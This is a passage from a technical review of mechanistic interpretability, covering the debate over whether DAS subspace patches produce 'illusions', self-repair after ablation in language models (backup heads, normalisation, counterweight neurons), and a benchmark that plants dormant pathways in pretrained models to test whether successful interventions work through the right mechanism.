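The added matrix abᵀ has rank one, so all of its outputs lie along the vector a. For an activation x, the edit adds (bᵀx)a to the layer's output. ROME sets a and b so that the layer produces a specified output for one subject and otherwise changes as little as possible.

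A patch along a direction v from source state s into base state u adds (vᵀs − vᵀu)Wv to the layer's output, which is also a number times a fixed vector. An edit with a = (vᵀs − vᵀu)Wv and b chosen so that bᵀu = 1 can therefore reproduce the output of any such patch exactly at the patched token. Unlike the patch, the edit also affects every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found negligible differences between the resulting predictions.

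The reverse holds only approximately. A patch direction must have length one, which limits how much the patch can add, so they allowed vectors of any length and replaced the source value with zero. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these interventions closely matched ROME's edits. They scored each intervention by how far it raised the probability of the new fact towards certainty, up to a maximum of 1. Without the null-space part, every score was below 0.001.

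This offers an explanation for the puzzling finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that do not seem to store it. Such an edit can work through a dormant direction, which is fine when the goal is to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the layer stores the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist and are common in MLP layers between communicating components, but object to calling them illusions. A network's activations vary with its inputs, and this variation need not avoid the null space of the next computation, so directions that really carry information will usually have a null-space part too. Wu and colleagues consider this a normal property of distributed representations and think a method such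 as DAS should be able to find these directions.

They support this with the toy network. Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the input to the output. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along the remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output rises to only 1.8 instead of 5. The remainder keeps 20% of the effect, so the test would classify the network's one obviously faithful direction as an illusion.

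They next object that there was little to explain in GPT-2 Small. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, although the model gets about 91.6% right. In earlier work with the Alpaca model, DAS reached about 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input, and they would treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also consider the fall in logit difference misleading. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

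They criticise the factual recall experiment even more strongly. It trains and tests a direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction only has to make the model return the source's answer. Many directions can probably do that, and there is no reason to think they would work for other facts. DAS has trainable parameters, so like any other machine learning method it needs many training examples and separate test examples.

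They also warn against inferring what a direction does from how activations vary along it. Earlier work found neurons in GPT-2 XL whose activations tracked a concept closely but had little or no effect on tasks that use the concept.

### How well the objections hold up

The 20% figure arises because the remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of one. This shrinks the patch by the square of the length, which is 0.2. If the remainder is rescaled to length one, it becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so the whole effect survives. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the original code rescales the vectors, but state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, whereas in this network it removes the illusion.

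However, the test still fails with the corrected calculation. The toy network's output depends on the state only through the direction (0, 2, 1), so the remainder of every direction either points that way or vanishes. When rescaled to length one, the mixed direction's remainder keeps the full effect, so the mixed direction also passes. Without rescaling, its remainder keeps 40% of the effect, twice as much as the remainder of h₃. The test of how much examples vary also fails. Natural states vary twice as much along the null-space part of h₃ as along its remainder, but only 1.2 times as much for the mixed direction, so h₃ looks more suspicious. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that these tests cannot identify the faithful direction in the toy network, though not for the reason they give.

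In GPT-2 Small, the test is more informative because W writes to 768 dimensions, so remainders can point in many directions. The MLP direction kept 29% of its effect and the residual-stream direction kept 91%. A layer that the model does use could still show a drop like the MLP direction's if much of the layer's variation lies in the null space. Patching the whole MLP layer did not push the model towards the wrong name at all, which is stronger evidence against the MLP direction.

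The toy network does not reproduce this contrast, because patching its whole state has the full effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example that does. In a numerical version, the state is (x, 0) and the output equals the second value. Patching the whole state from x = 5 into x = 1 leaves the output at 0. The difference between the two states is (4, 0), so patching only along the direction (1, 1)/√2 adds (2, 2) and raises the output from 0 to 2.

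The objection about the 4.2% is correct if the question is whether DAS located the name order in the MLP layer. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also got about 4% there, against 70% in the residual stream. But a patch can have a substantial effect even if it changes few answers. The average logit difference in this dataset is 3.3, so a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a much larger shift than the one from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the order signal and three heads mainly read it, so a single component will rarely change the answer alone.

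Results from the reply itself support them on this. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. Even together, these two scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the heads share the information, but took the MLP layer's 4% as a sign that it carries hardly any. A low score alone can't establish either conclusion. Other evidence distinguishes the heads from the MLP layer, such as the effect of patching each as a whole.

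The criticism of the factual recall experiment is justified, since the experiment did not test whether the directions work for other facts. The criticism does not apply to the name task, where the test sentences used new names and a new template. Makelov and colleagues found overfitting when they trained DAS on a small dataset with only two names, but the overfitting did not produce strong effects in unrelated layers. In their ICLR 2024 paper, they add that the illusion seems to be strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

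### Whether patched states remain natural

Wu and colleagues call a network's natural states, those it can reach on some input, the "data-induced submanifold". They write that "interchange interventions will operate on this submanifold by construction". If that were true of subspace patching, the method could not produce off-distribution states at the patched site, and much of the worry about artefacts would disappear.

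The toy network is a counterexample to the statement. Wu and colleagues themselves note that its natural states form the line (x, 0, x). Patching h₃ produces (1, 0, 5) and patching the mixed direction produces (3, 2, 1), neither of which lies on the line. A patch along a single direction stays on the line only if the direction is parallel to the line, so that the patch replaces the whole state, or perpendicular to it, so that the patch changes nothing. The statement is true only of the two pieces that a patch combines, since each comes from a natural state.

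### Two contributions that normally cancel

Both sides noticed that the toy network allows another description, in which the mixed direction is not dormant. Let s be the activation along the mixed direction and t the activation along (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The output is then

y = √2·s + √2·t + h₃

Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x on a natural input x, copying the input in two ways and subtracting one copy. Patching along the mixed direction changes only the first term, from 1 to 5, so the output becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

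Under this description, s always carries the input, but t cancels the contribution of s. The patch changes the output because it breaks the correlation between s and t, so they no longer cancel. In the original coordinates, the same patch only activates h₂, which the network never uses. A researcher working with s and t might instead conclude that the network relies on the relation between them.

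Makelov and colleagues show that the three axes can also be rotated so that the mixed direction carries the input to the output, one of the remaining axes is disconnected, and the other is dormant. In these coordinates, h₃ is a combination of the disconnected and dormant axes, so the calculation that made the mixed direction look illusory now makes h₃ look illusory. The network's natural behaviour doesn't determine which set of axes is correct, so choosing between them requires an assumption about which units are meaningful.

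For GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues assume that attention heads and MLP layers are such units. A rotation that made the MLP direction look faithful would have to mix the layer's activations with those of other components. They consider such mixtures unhelpful because earlier research found that heads often move and compare information from the prompt, while MLP layers have more to do with recalling facts and common word pairs.

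They admit that their experiments cannot rule out two subspaces within the MLP layer that both carry the name order and cancel each other. Whole attention heads do partly cancel each other in real models, as the negative name movers in this task do. They nevertheless think cancellation within the layer unlikely, for three reasons:

- The directions turn up even with random MLP weights, so they do not depend on anything the layer has learned.
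- Strong contributions that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common.
- Their argument predicts a direction of this kind in every MLP layer between two communicating components. Most circuits seem to involve few components, so it would be surprising if all these layers took part in the task.

The random-weight result is the most persuasive of these reasons. If a random layer contains a pair of subspaces that fit the description, fitting it is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The second reason is weaker because exact cancellation requires no coincidence. For any disconnected and dormant pair, the sum and difference of the two directions cancel automatically, as s and t do.

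### Which disagreements are empirical

Both sides agree on the algebra and on roughly how often the patches in GPT-2 Small change the answer, and both predict that directions like the one in the MLP layer are common. Experiments could test some of their disagreements. Testing the factual recall directions on other facts would show whether they generalise. Researchers could also look for ordinary text on which the MLP layer writes the name order to the residual stream. If they found some, the layer would have a real pathway that is inactive or cancelled in this task.

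Whether the MLP direction is an illusion depends mostly on what a successful patch should mean. The patch is a partial success, and there is no illusion, if the claim is that changing this direction can control the answer. But someone who concluded from the patch that the layer passes on the name order in normal operation would be mistaken, because the evidence is against that. Wu and colleagues say that well-supported examples would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". However, latent structure that only an intervention can activate does not explain how the model handles ordinary inputs.

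Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, wrote with both sides of the dispute. He is an author of the reply and of the ICLR version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues, which kept the word "illusion". That version also states the hypothesis as a testable prediction that trained language models contain directions in MLP layers that strongly shift the answer when patched, but shift it much less when their null-space part is removed.

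Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid the problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) selects subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, instead of those with the largest effect, so that values from different inputs should combine more freely. It also follows the advice to patch the residual stream. In the toy network, a strict independence requirement would exclude not only the mixed direction but also h₃, which always equals h₁. It would leave only subspaces whose patch replaces the whole state or changes nothing.

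Tanyel and Ayvaz reanalysed the dispute in November 2026, using whole-state patching as the reference. They confirm that patching the mixed direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. They also prove, to first order, that this holds for the direction the output depends on whenever that direction is the same for all pairs of inputs. This explains why the rescaled remainder of h₃ keeps its full effect. The size of the effect therefore cannot reveal a problem with the mixed direction in the toy network, but it can in the MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, where patching the direction gives 46.7% and patching the whole layer gives −8%.

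They regard it as a matter of interpretation whether an effect that whole-state patching does not produce is an illusion. They leave open whether ordinary inputs, as well as interventions, can activate the pathways behind such effects. How often patches rely on these pathways in practice is also uncertain. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that DAS readily uses hidden pathways planted in language models, but that successful patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models almost never show signs of relying on one.

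## Self-repair after ablation

Most of the artefacts described so far make a component or relation look more important than it is, but self-repair makes a component look less important. When a researcher ablates a component, later components can change in a way that offsets part of the damage. The test may then find no drop in performance even though the intact network relied on the ablated component.

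### Direct and total effect

A transformer normalises the residual stream, dividing it by its overall size, just before converting it into logits. If a researcher holds this divisor fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions, one from each component.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use these contributions to separate two meanings of importance. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output when only the ablated component's own contribution changes and all other components keep their ordinary values. The total effect is the change when the later components recompute their outputs as well, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

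self-repair = total effect − direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Two made-up networks show how a later component can offset the loss of an earlier one. In both, a component P contributes 2 to the score of the right answer. Network D also has a later component N, which subtracts 70% of P's contribution, a proportion taken from an example by Rushing and Nanda. Network E instead has a backup Q, which contributes 1.4 if P contributes less than 1, and nothing otherwise.

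| | P | N or Q | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network D, ordinary run | 2 | −1.4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Network D, P halved | 1 | −0.7 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Network D, P removed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Network E, ordinary run | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Network E, P halved | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Network E, P removed | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Removing P has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of −0.6 in both networks, so the self-repair is 1.4. N subtracts from P's contribution in every ordinary run, and removing P leaves it nothing to subtract from. Q, by contrast, is inactive until someone intervenes, so it is a hidden pathway, although a helpful one. The two networks can be distinguished by halving P, though not by removing it completely.

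McGrath and colleagues describe a purer version of Q. Their toy component adds nothing when an activation x equals the input u, and adds u otherwise. In an ordinary run x always equals u, so only an intervention can activate the component. The unit in network B has the same structure, but it causes damage, whereas the toy component prevents it.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while studying the name task in GPT-2 Small. They measured direct effects by path patching, which changes a head's output only along the paths to the logits that avoid other attention heads. Three name movers had the largest positive effects. When the researchers ablated these three, other heads began moving the name to the output. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

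*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) measures self-repair. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

McDougall and colleagues found part of the explanation in 2023. They showed that L10H7, one of the negative name movers, lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. When that prediction is weaker, L10H7 subtracts less, as N does in network D.

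McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and recorded how much every layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer before and after. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on that layer.

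Two changes accounted for the difference. In the main examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated, a response named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. At middle depths, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response there came from the late MLP layers, so the most predictable case of self-repair in this model looks more like network D than network E.

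Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But the Chinchilla model also self-repairs and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, since robustness to an ablation that never happens in use seems a waste of parameters. They conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components and so favour networks that tolerate the damage.

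### Normalisation, neurons and noise

Both of these studies covered narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on general text, including a million tokens of the training data of the open language model Pythia-1B, by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They repeated the experiment on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. These included some last-layer heads in models where no other attention head or MLP layer comes after them, so only the final normalisation could be responsible for the self-repair of those heads.

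Let S be the size of the residual stream before the ablation and S′ its size afterwards. If nothing but the normalisation follows the head, then

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is −0.5 and the ablation shrinks the residual stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The total effect is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the direct loss in the logit has disappeared, although no other component has changed its output.

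The residual stream tends to shrink because the outputs of different components often point in similar directions, so removing one shortens the sum. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with its output from other text, 99% when it was replaced with a mean, and 100% when it was replaced with zero. Across many layers, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda regard this figure as a rough indication, because the share varies so much between tokens that they had to cap it between 0% and 100% before averaging.

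Small numbers of MLP neurons account for another part of self-repair. The neurons that repaired most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

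The averages hid a lot of variation. For the same head, self-repair was negligible on some tokens and larger than the original loss on others, where ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. They had at first thought it served a purpose in the model, but the normalisation result made them suspect that much of it might be a side effect of pushing the model off-distribution.

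### Ablating candidates after the primary set

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that if a backup is completely inactive in ordinary runs, no measurement of individual components in those runs can distinguish it from a component that does nothing. The paper therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set, such as the three name movers. The candidate's score is the size of its effect in the second case minus the size in the first. This score summarises the candidate's interaction effects with the primary set.

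In network E, ablating Q has no effect while P is present but lowers the score by 1.4 once P is removed, so its effect grows by 1.4. In network D, ablating N raises the score by 1.4 while P is present and has no effect once P is removed, so its effect shrinks by 1.4. A large increase in effect therefore identifies components that start to matter when P is removed, not those that stop lowering the score.

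The method's success rate at ranking backup heads above other heads in GPT-2 Small depends on which heads are ablated. The rate is 94% for the three name movers, but about 40%, slightly worse than chance, for sixteen other sets of three heads matched to them in depth and in the damage their ablation causes. When the researchers held all the normalisation divisors at their ordinary values, the rate for the name movers rose to 98% and the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so normalisation does not explain the result.

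They then removed the name movers and fixed the eight known backups at their ordinary outputs, so the backups could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, twice the drop from removing the name movers alone. Fixing the eight heads the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, and fixing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a large spread. But fixing heads this way also creates a mixed state, so part of the extra drop could be an artefact.

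Evidence beyond the name task is weaker. The scores agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### The dose scale

Removing a signal completely tests later components at only one intervention strength, so it cannot show whether they respond gradually or switch on abruptly. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore varied the strength. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in one detail, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two MLP neurons (the "core") accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

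Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement at hand and a′ its activation on the partner statement. The researchers set the neuron to

(a + a′)/2 + (λ/2)(a − a′)

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its ordinary value, at 0 it sits halfway between the two statements, and at −1 it takes the partner's value.

Any ablation of the neuron corresponds to a dose that depends on the data. If a is 3 and a′ is −1, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −0.5. If a is 3 and a′ is 2, the same ablation is a dose of −5, far beyond the partner's value. Replacing the activation with its mean gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 for individual pairs of statements. Replacing it with the activation from a random statement in a balanced set gives a dose near 1 if that statement is of the same kind as the original, and near −1 if it is not.

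At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later direction supported the right verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where they had also adjusted the core, by the same dose. The support, E, is the resulting fall in the model's preference for the right verdict, and is negative if the direction opposes it. They then fitted a straight line:

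E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the fitted support that does not depend on the core. A direction with a positive slope γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16. Its fitted support is −2.95 in the ordinary run, −1.79 with the core halfway to its partner's value, and −0.63 with the core at that value. The neuron opposes the right verdict throughout this range, but its opposition weakens as the core moves toward its partner's value, and this weakening would count as repair in an ablation study.

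Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the core, mostly single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress truth-related words. Sixty-eight had slopes reliably different from zero, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that exists before any ablation.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope. A second negative name mover had a curved response, which became nearly straight once L10H7 was controlled along with the core.

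### How far the dose results reach

The figure of 68 out of 81 counts directions whose response has a slope, whether or not the response is straight. The researchers tested straightness separately, at doses of ½ and −½, after fixing the lines. The lines' predictions were typically off by no more than 9% of each direction's range of response. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the lines' weighted squared error, but the curvature was slight. Both new doses lie between doses already used for the fit, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment is stronger evidence for a smooth response than for a linear one.

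The comparison also averaged over hundreds of pairs of statements, which could hide switches. If a backup switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, and those doses were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average would be a straight line.

The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond −1, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions remain linear. Ahmad and colleagues call the inner range "on-manifold" because the core neuron's values there lie between two that occur naturally, but this is true only of that neuron. At a dose of −1, it has the value for a false statement while earlier layers, and other components in its own layer, still process a true one. This combination may never occur naturally, so a linear response in this range does not show that the network stayed within its natural states.

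Normalisation explains very little of the response in these experiments, at most 4.5% for the three neurons that the researchers checked and at most 0.6% within the range of the law. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because removing a head shrinks the residual stream, while swapping in a partner's value need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not extend to ablations that delete something.

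The larger difficulty is the meaning of "opposition". A negative slope means that a direction's support rises as the core's signal weakens, but the direction need not have opposed the right verdict to begin with. One counterweight in Mistral-7B has an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its support is 0.002 in the ordinary run, 0.095 with the core halfway and 0.188 with the core at its partner's value. This neuron is nearly inactive in the ordinary run and becomes useful as the core fails, which is how most people would describe a backup. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small also contributed positively before the ablation. The dose results are good evidence against a sudden switch common to all inputs, but they fit a backup that comes on gradually just as well. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether some components act only under ablation.

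### How much is opposition and how much is backup

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that retrieve the right name in the name task. They split the resulting self-repair into three parts that add up to the whole: the changes in the suppression heads, the changes in all other components and the effect of the final normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, the suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by 0.41. When the researchers removed the ten most important retrieval heads, the total repair was 0.97. The suppression heads contributed 0.32 of this, about a third, by suppressing less. Other components contributed 0.51 and normalisation 0.14. The 0.51 is a net figure that includes any neurons that subtract less than before, so it does not measure dormant backups alone.

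The balance depends heavily on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing heads with a combined contribution of 0.5. The 410-million-parameter model made up for 0.55, so it performed slightly better than before. The 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.38 of the 0.5. Ablation may therefore understate a component's importance more in small models, including the GPT-2 models used in much of this research, than in large ones.

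The same work suggests that later layers suppress the right name to correct an earlier excess. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. The two largest models had no such excess and little suppression. During training, excess and suppression broadly rose and fell together, though this is only a correlation.

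### A natural mechanism or a response to an unnatural state

The opposing components are the most plausibly natural source of self-repair. They lower the right answer's logit in every ordinary run where researchers have measured them, and a component that subtracts in proportion to a signal will subtract less when the signal weakens for any reason. The final normalisation is also part of every ordinary run, but the repair it produces is a by-product of arithmetic and gives no evidence about what the network uses.

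Backup heads are harder to classify. Rushing and Nanda report that on general text these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation, so their ability to do so is not an artefact. The researchers tentatively suggest that each layer improves on a running guess, with a head performing a task only if earlier heads have not. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads did copy names. However, they note that induction heads and some other common types do not seem to have backups, which counts against this explanation.

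Networks can also recover from damage other than an overwritten activation. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models still continued many sequences correctly after the researchers corrupted some of the numbers. Here the network computed every activation itself, so no patch mixed two runs. However, recovery from a corrupted input may work quite differently from recovery after an ablation, and the corrupted sequences were themselves unlike anything in training.

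No experiment has yet shown how often backups respond to a state that ordinary text could produce. Self-repair is probably a mixture of constant opposition between components, a side effect of normalisation, and backups whose natural role researchers have only partly established.

### What self-repair means for relations

The answer matters when testing whether a network uses a relation. Suppose that a and b match on some ordinary inputs and differ on others, and that a component P adds 2 to the score when they match and subtracts 2 when they differ. If a researcher patches b so that a match becomes a mismatch, the direct effect on the score is −4.

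If a component like N removes 70% of whatever P adds, the contribution after N is 0.6 for a match and −0.6 for a mismatch, so the patch lowers the score by 1.2. An ordinary input on which a and b differ would also give −0.6, so the small total effect is correct. The network's output depends only slightly on the relation, and the direct effect of −4 would exaggerate that dependence.

Now suppose that N is absent, but a backup works out the match from a second copy of the information that the patch left alone. The backup adds 2.8, but only when its result conflicts with P's. The patch again lowers the score by 1.2. On ordinary inputs, however, the two copies never conflict, so the backup adds nothing and the real difference between a match and a mismatch is 4. The patch therefore understates this difference by 70%.

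A researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing the patched run with ordinary inputs on which the relation differs, provided such inputs exist and are otherwise similar. If a and b always match, no such inputs exist, and a small effect could mean weak reliance, strong reliance with a backup, or no reliance.

The backup in this example also depends on a relation between P's result and the second copy. Patching could reveal an interaction between the two that ordinary inputs never trigger. The same hidden pathway can therefore lead researchers to miss a comparison the network makes or to infer one it doesn't make.

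Normalisation is less of a problem for such tests. The final divisor scales all logits by nearly the same positive factor, so it can shrink a measured fall in the logit difference but has almost no effect on accuracy. Backups and released opposition can both affect accuracy, because they can change which answer has the highest logit.

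## Experiments with hidden pathways planted in real models

Disputes about whether a patch worked through the right mechanism are hard to settle because nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained language model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives this lack of ground truth as the reason interpretability results are so hard to evaluate. Makelov and colleagues admit that a "ground truth" explanation is hard even to define.

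One way around this is to use models with a known mechanism, such as the transformers that *Tracr* (2023) compiles from programs. *InterpBench* (2024) trains small transformers to implement known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr models and one is a simplified version of the circuit for the name task. But according to the review, results on compiled models may not carry over to models that learned their own algorithms.

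In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen add pathways to real pretrained models. These pathways output zero on every prompt in their benchmark, so the model answers those prompts as before. An intervention can activate the pathways, and switching them off then shows how much of the intervention's result came from them.

### How the benchmark works

The four models are GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model continues phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the other, it continues phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The two prompts in each pair differ only in number or gender. An intervention changes the residual stream at one position in one layer, and it succeeds if the model then gives the answer that fits the source prompt.

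The planted units sit two or four layers later and read x, the input to the MLP at the last position:

activation = max(0, u·x − b)

Here u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. Suppose u·x normally lies between −2 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and b is 2.3. The unit is then inactive on every benchmark prompt, but an intervention that raises u·x to 3.3 gives it an activation of 1. Liu and Chen scaled the units so that raising u·x one standard deviation above b shifts the logit difference by about 3.

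Each modified model has 24 such units. Half read directions along which natural inputs vary a lot, so an intervention can activate them by going too far along those directions. The other half read directions along which natural inputs barely vary, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Some units push towards the answer that normally goes with their direction, which can make a wrong mechanism look right. The rest push either way at random.

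There are four types of pathway, which differ in how the units affect the output:

| Type | What the pathway changes | Do single units leave their natural range? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units change the logits directly | Yes |
| Hijack | One existing MLP neuron with a strong effect on the answer | Yes |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | No |

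On each model, Liu and Chen replaced the whole state, added a mean difference at up to five times its normal size, and patched along DAS directions at up to four times the normal strength. They trained some of these directions on the original model and others on the model with planted pathways. They also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions along which natural states vary most, or the direction that DAS had found in the original model. If those directions contain the real signal, any success of restricted DAS must come from something other than that signal.

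They labelled each intervention by comparing the logit difference between the two answers with the pathways on and off. An intervention is "pathway-dominated" if the pathways supply more than half of that difference. It is a "wrong-mechanism success" if it produces the source's answer only while the pathways are on. For example, if the difference is 2 with the pathways on and 0.5 with them off, the intervention is pathway-dominated, but it would have produced the same answer without them. If the difference falls from 2 to −1 when the pathways are turned off, it is a wrong-mechanism success. The whole study, including runs on unmodified models, covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

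### Why distance fails as a warning sign

One way to find patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested two measures from earlier work: the distance to the nearest natural state, and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural states (local PCA).

They scored each measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score wrong-mechanism successes lower than the others.

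On the gender task, both distances scored below chance, between 0.21 and 0.46, for every model and type of pathway. A score of 0.21 means that the wrong-mechanism success is closer to the natural states than the right-mechanism success in about four out of five comparisons. On the agreement task, both distances scored below chance in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B and close to chance in the Pythia models. The highest score for either distance in any setting was 0.62.

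Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the model's answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Suppose the logit difference initially favours the base answer by 4, and each step along a direction moves it by 1 towards the source answer. Without a pathway, the answer changes after 4 steps. If a pathway switches on after 2 steps and contributes another 3 per step, the answer changes after 2.5 steps. Successes between 2.5 and 4 steps depend on the pathway, while those beyond 4 would have happened anyway, so the wrong-mechanism successes are closer to the starting point.

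Distance is somewhat informative across all attempted interventions. When Liu and Chen used the local-PCA distance to identify pathway-dominated interventions among successes and failures together, it scored between 0.53 and 0.84. But researchers usually base their claims on successful interventions, and distance does not help identify the pathway-dominated ones among those.

Distance-based detectors also raise false alarms. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each detector to catch 90% of the interventions that relied on a planted pathway. At these settings, the site distances also flagged 93% to 100% of harmless movements in the null space.

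Two more refined measures gave inconsistent results. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, scored 0.60 to 0.82 in GPT-2 but only 0.28 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B. A test proposed by Grant and colleagues adds the unnatural part of a patched state to natural states and checks whether the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

A better model of the natural states might help, but it would still cover only the intervention site. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on one billion residual stream activations and used it to make steered text more fluent. Liu and Chen group this method with the distance measures, though they did not test it.

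### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose to look at what happens after the intervention instead. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), takes four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last position, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Perform the intervention and note which answer the model gives.
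3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the layers before it.
4. Measure how much of the margin disappears, and divide it by the median margin in natural runs. If the margin grows instead, the score is zero.

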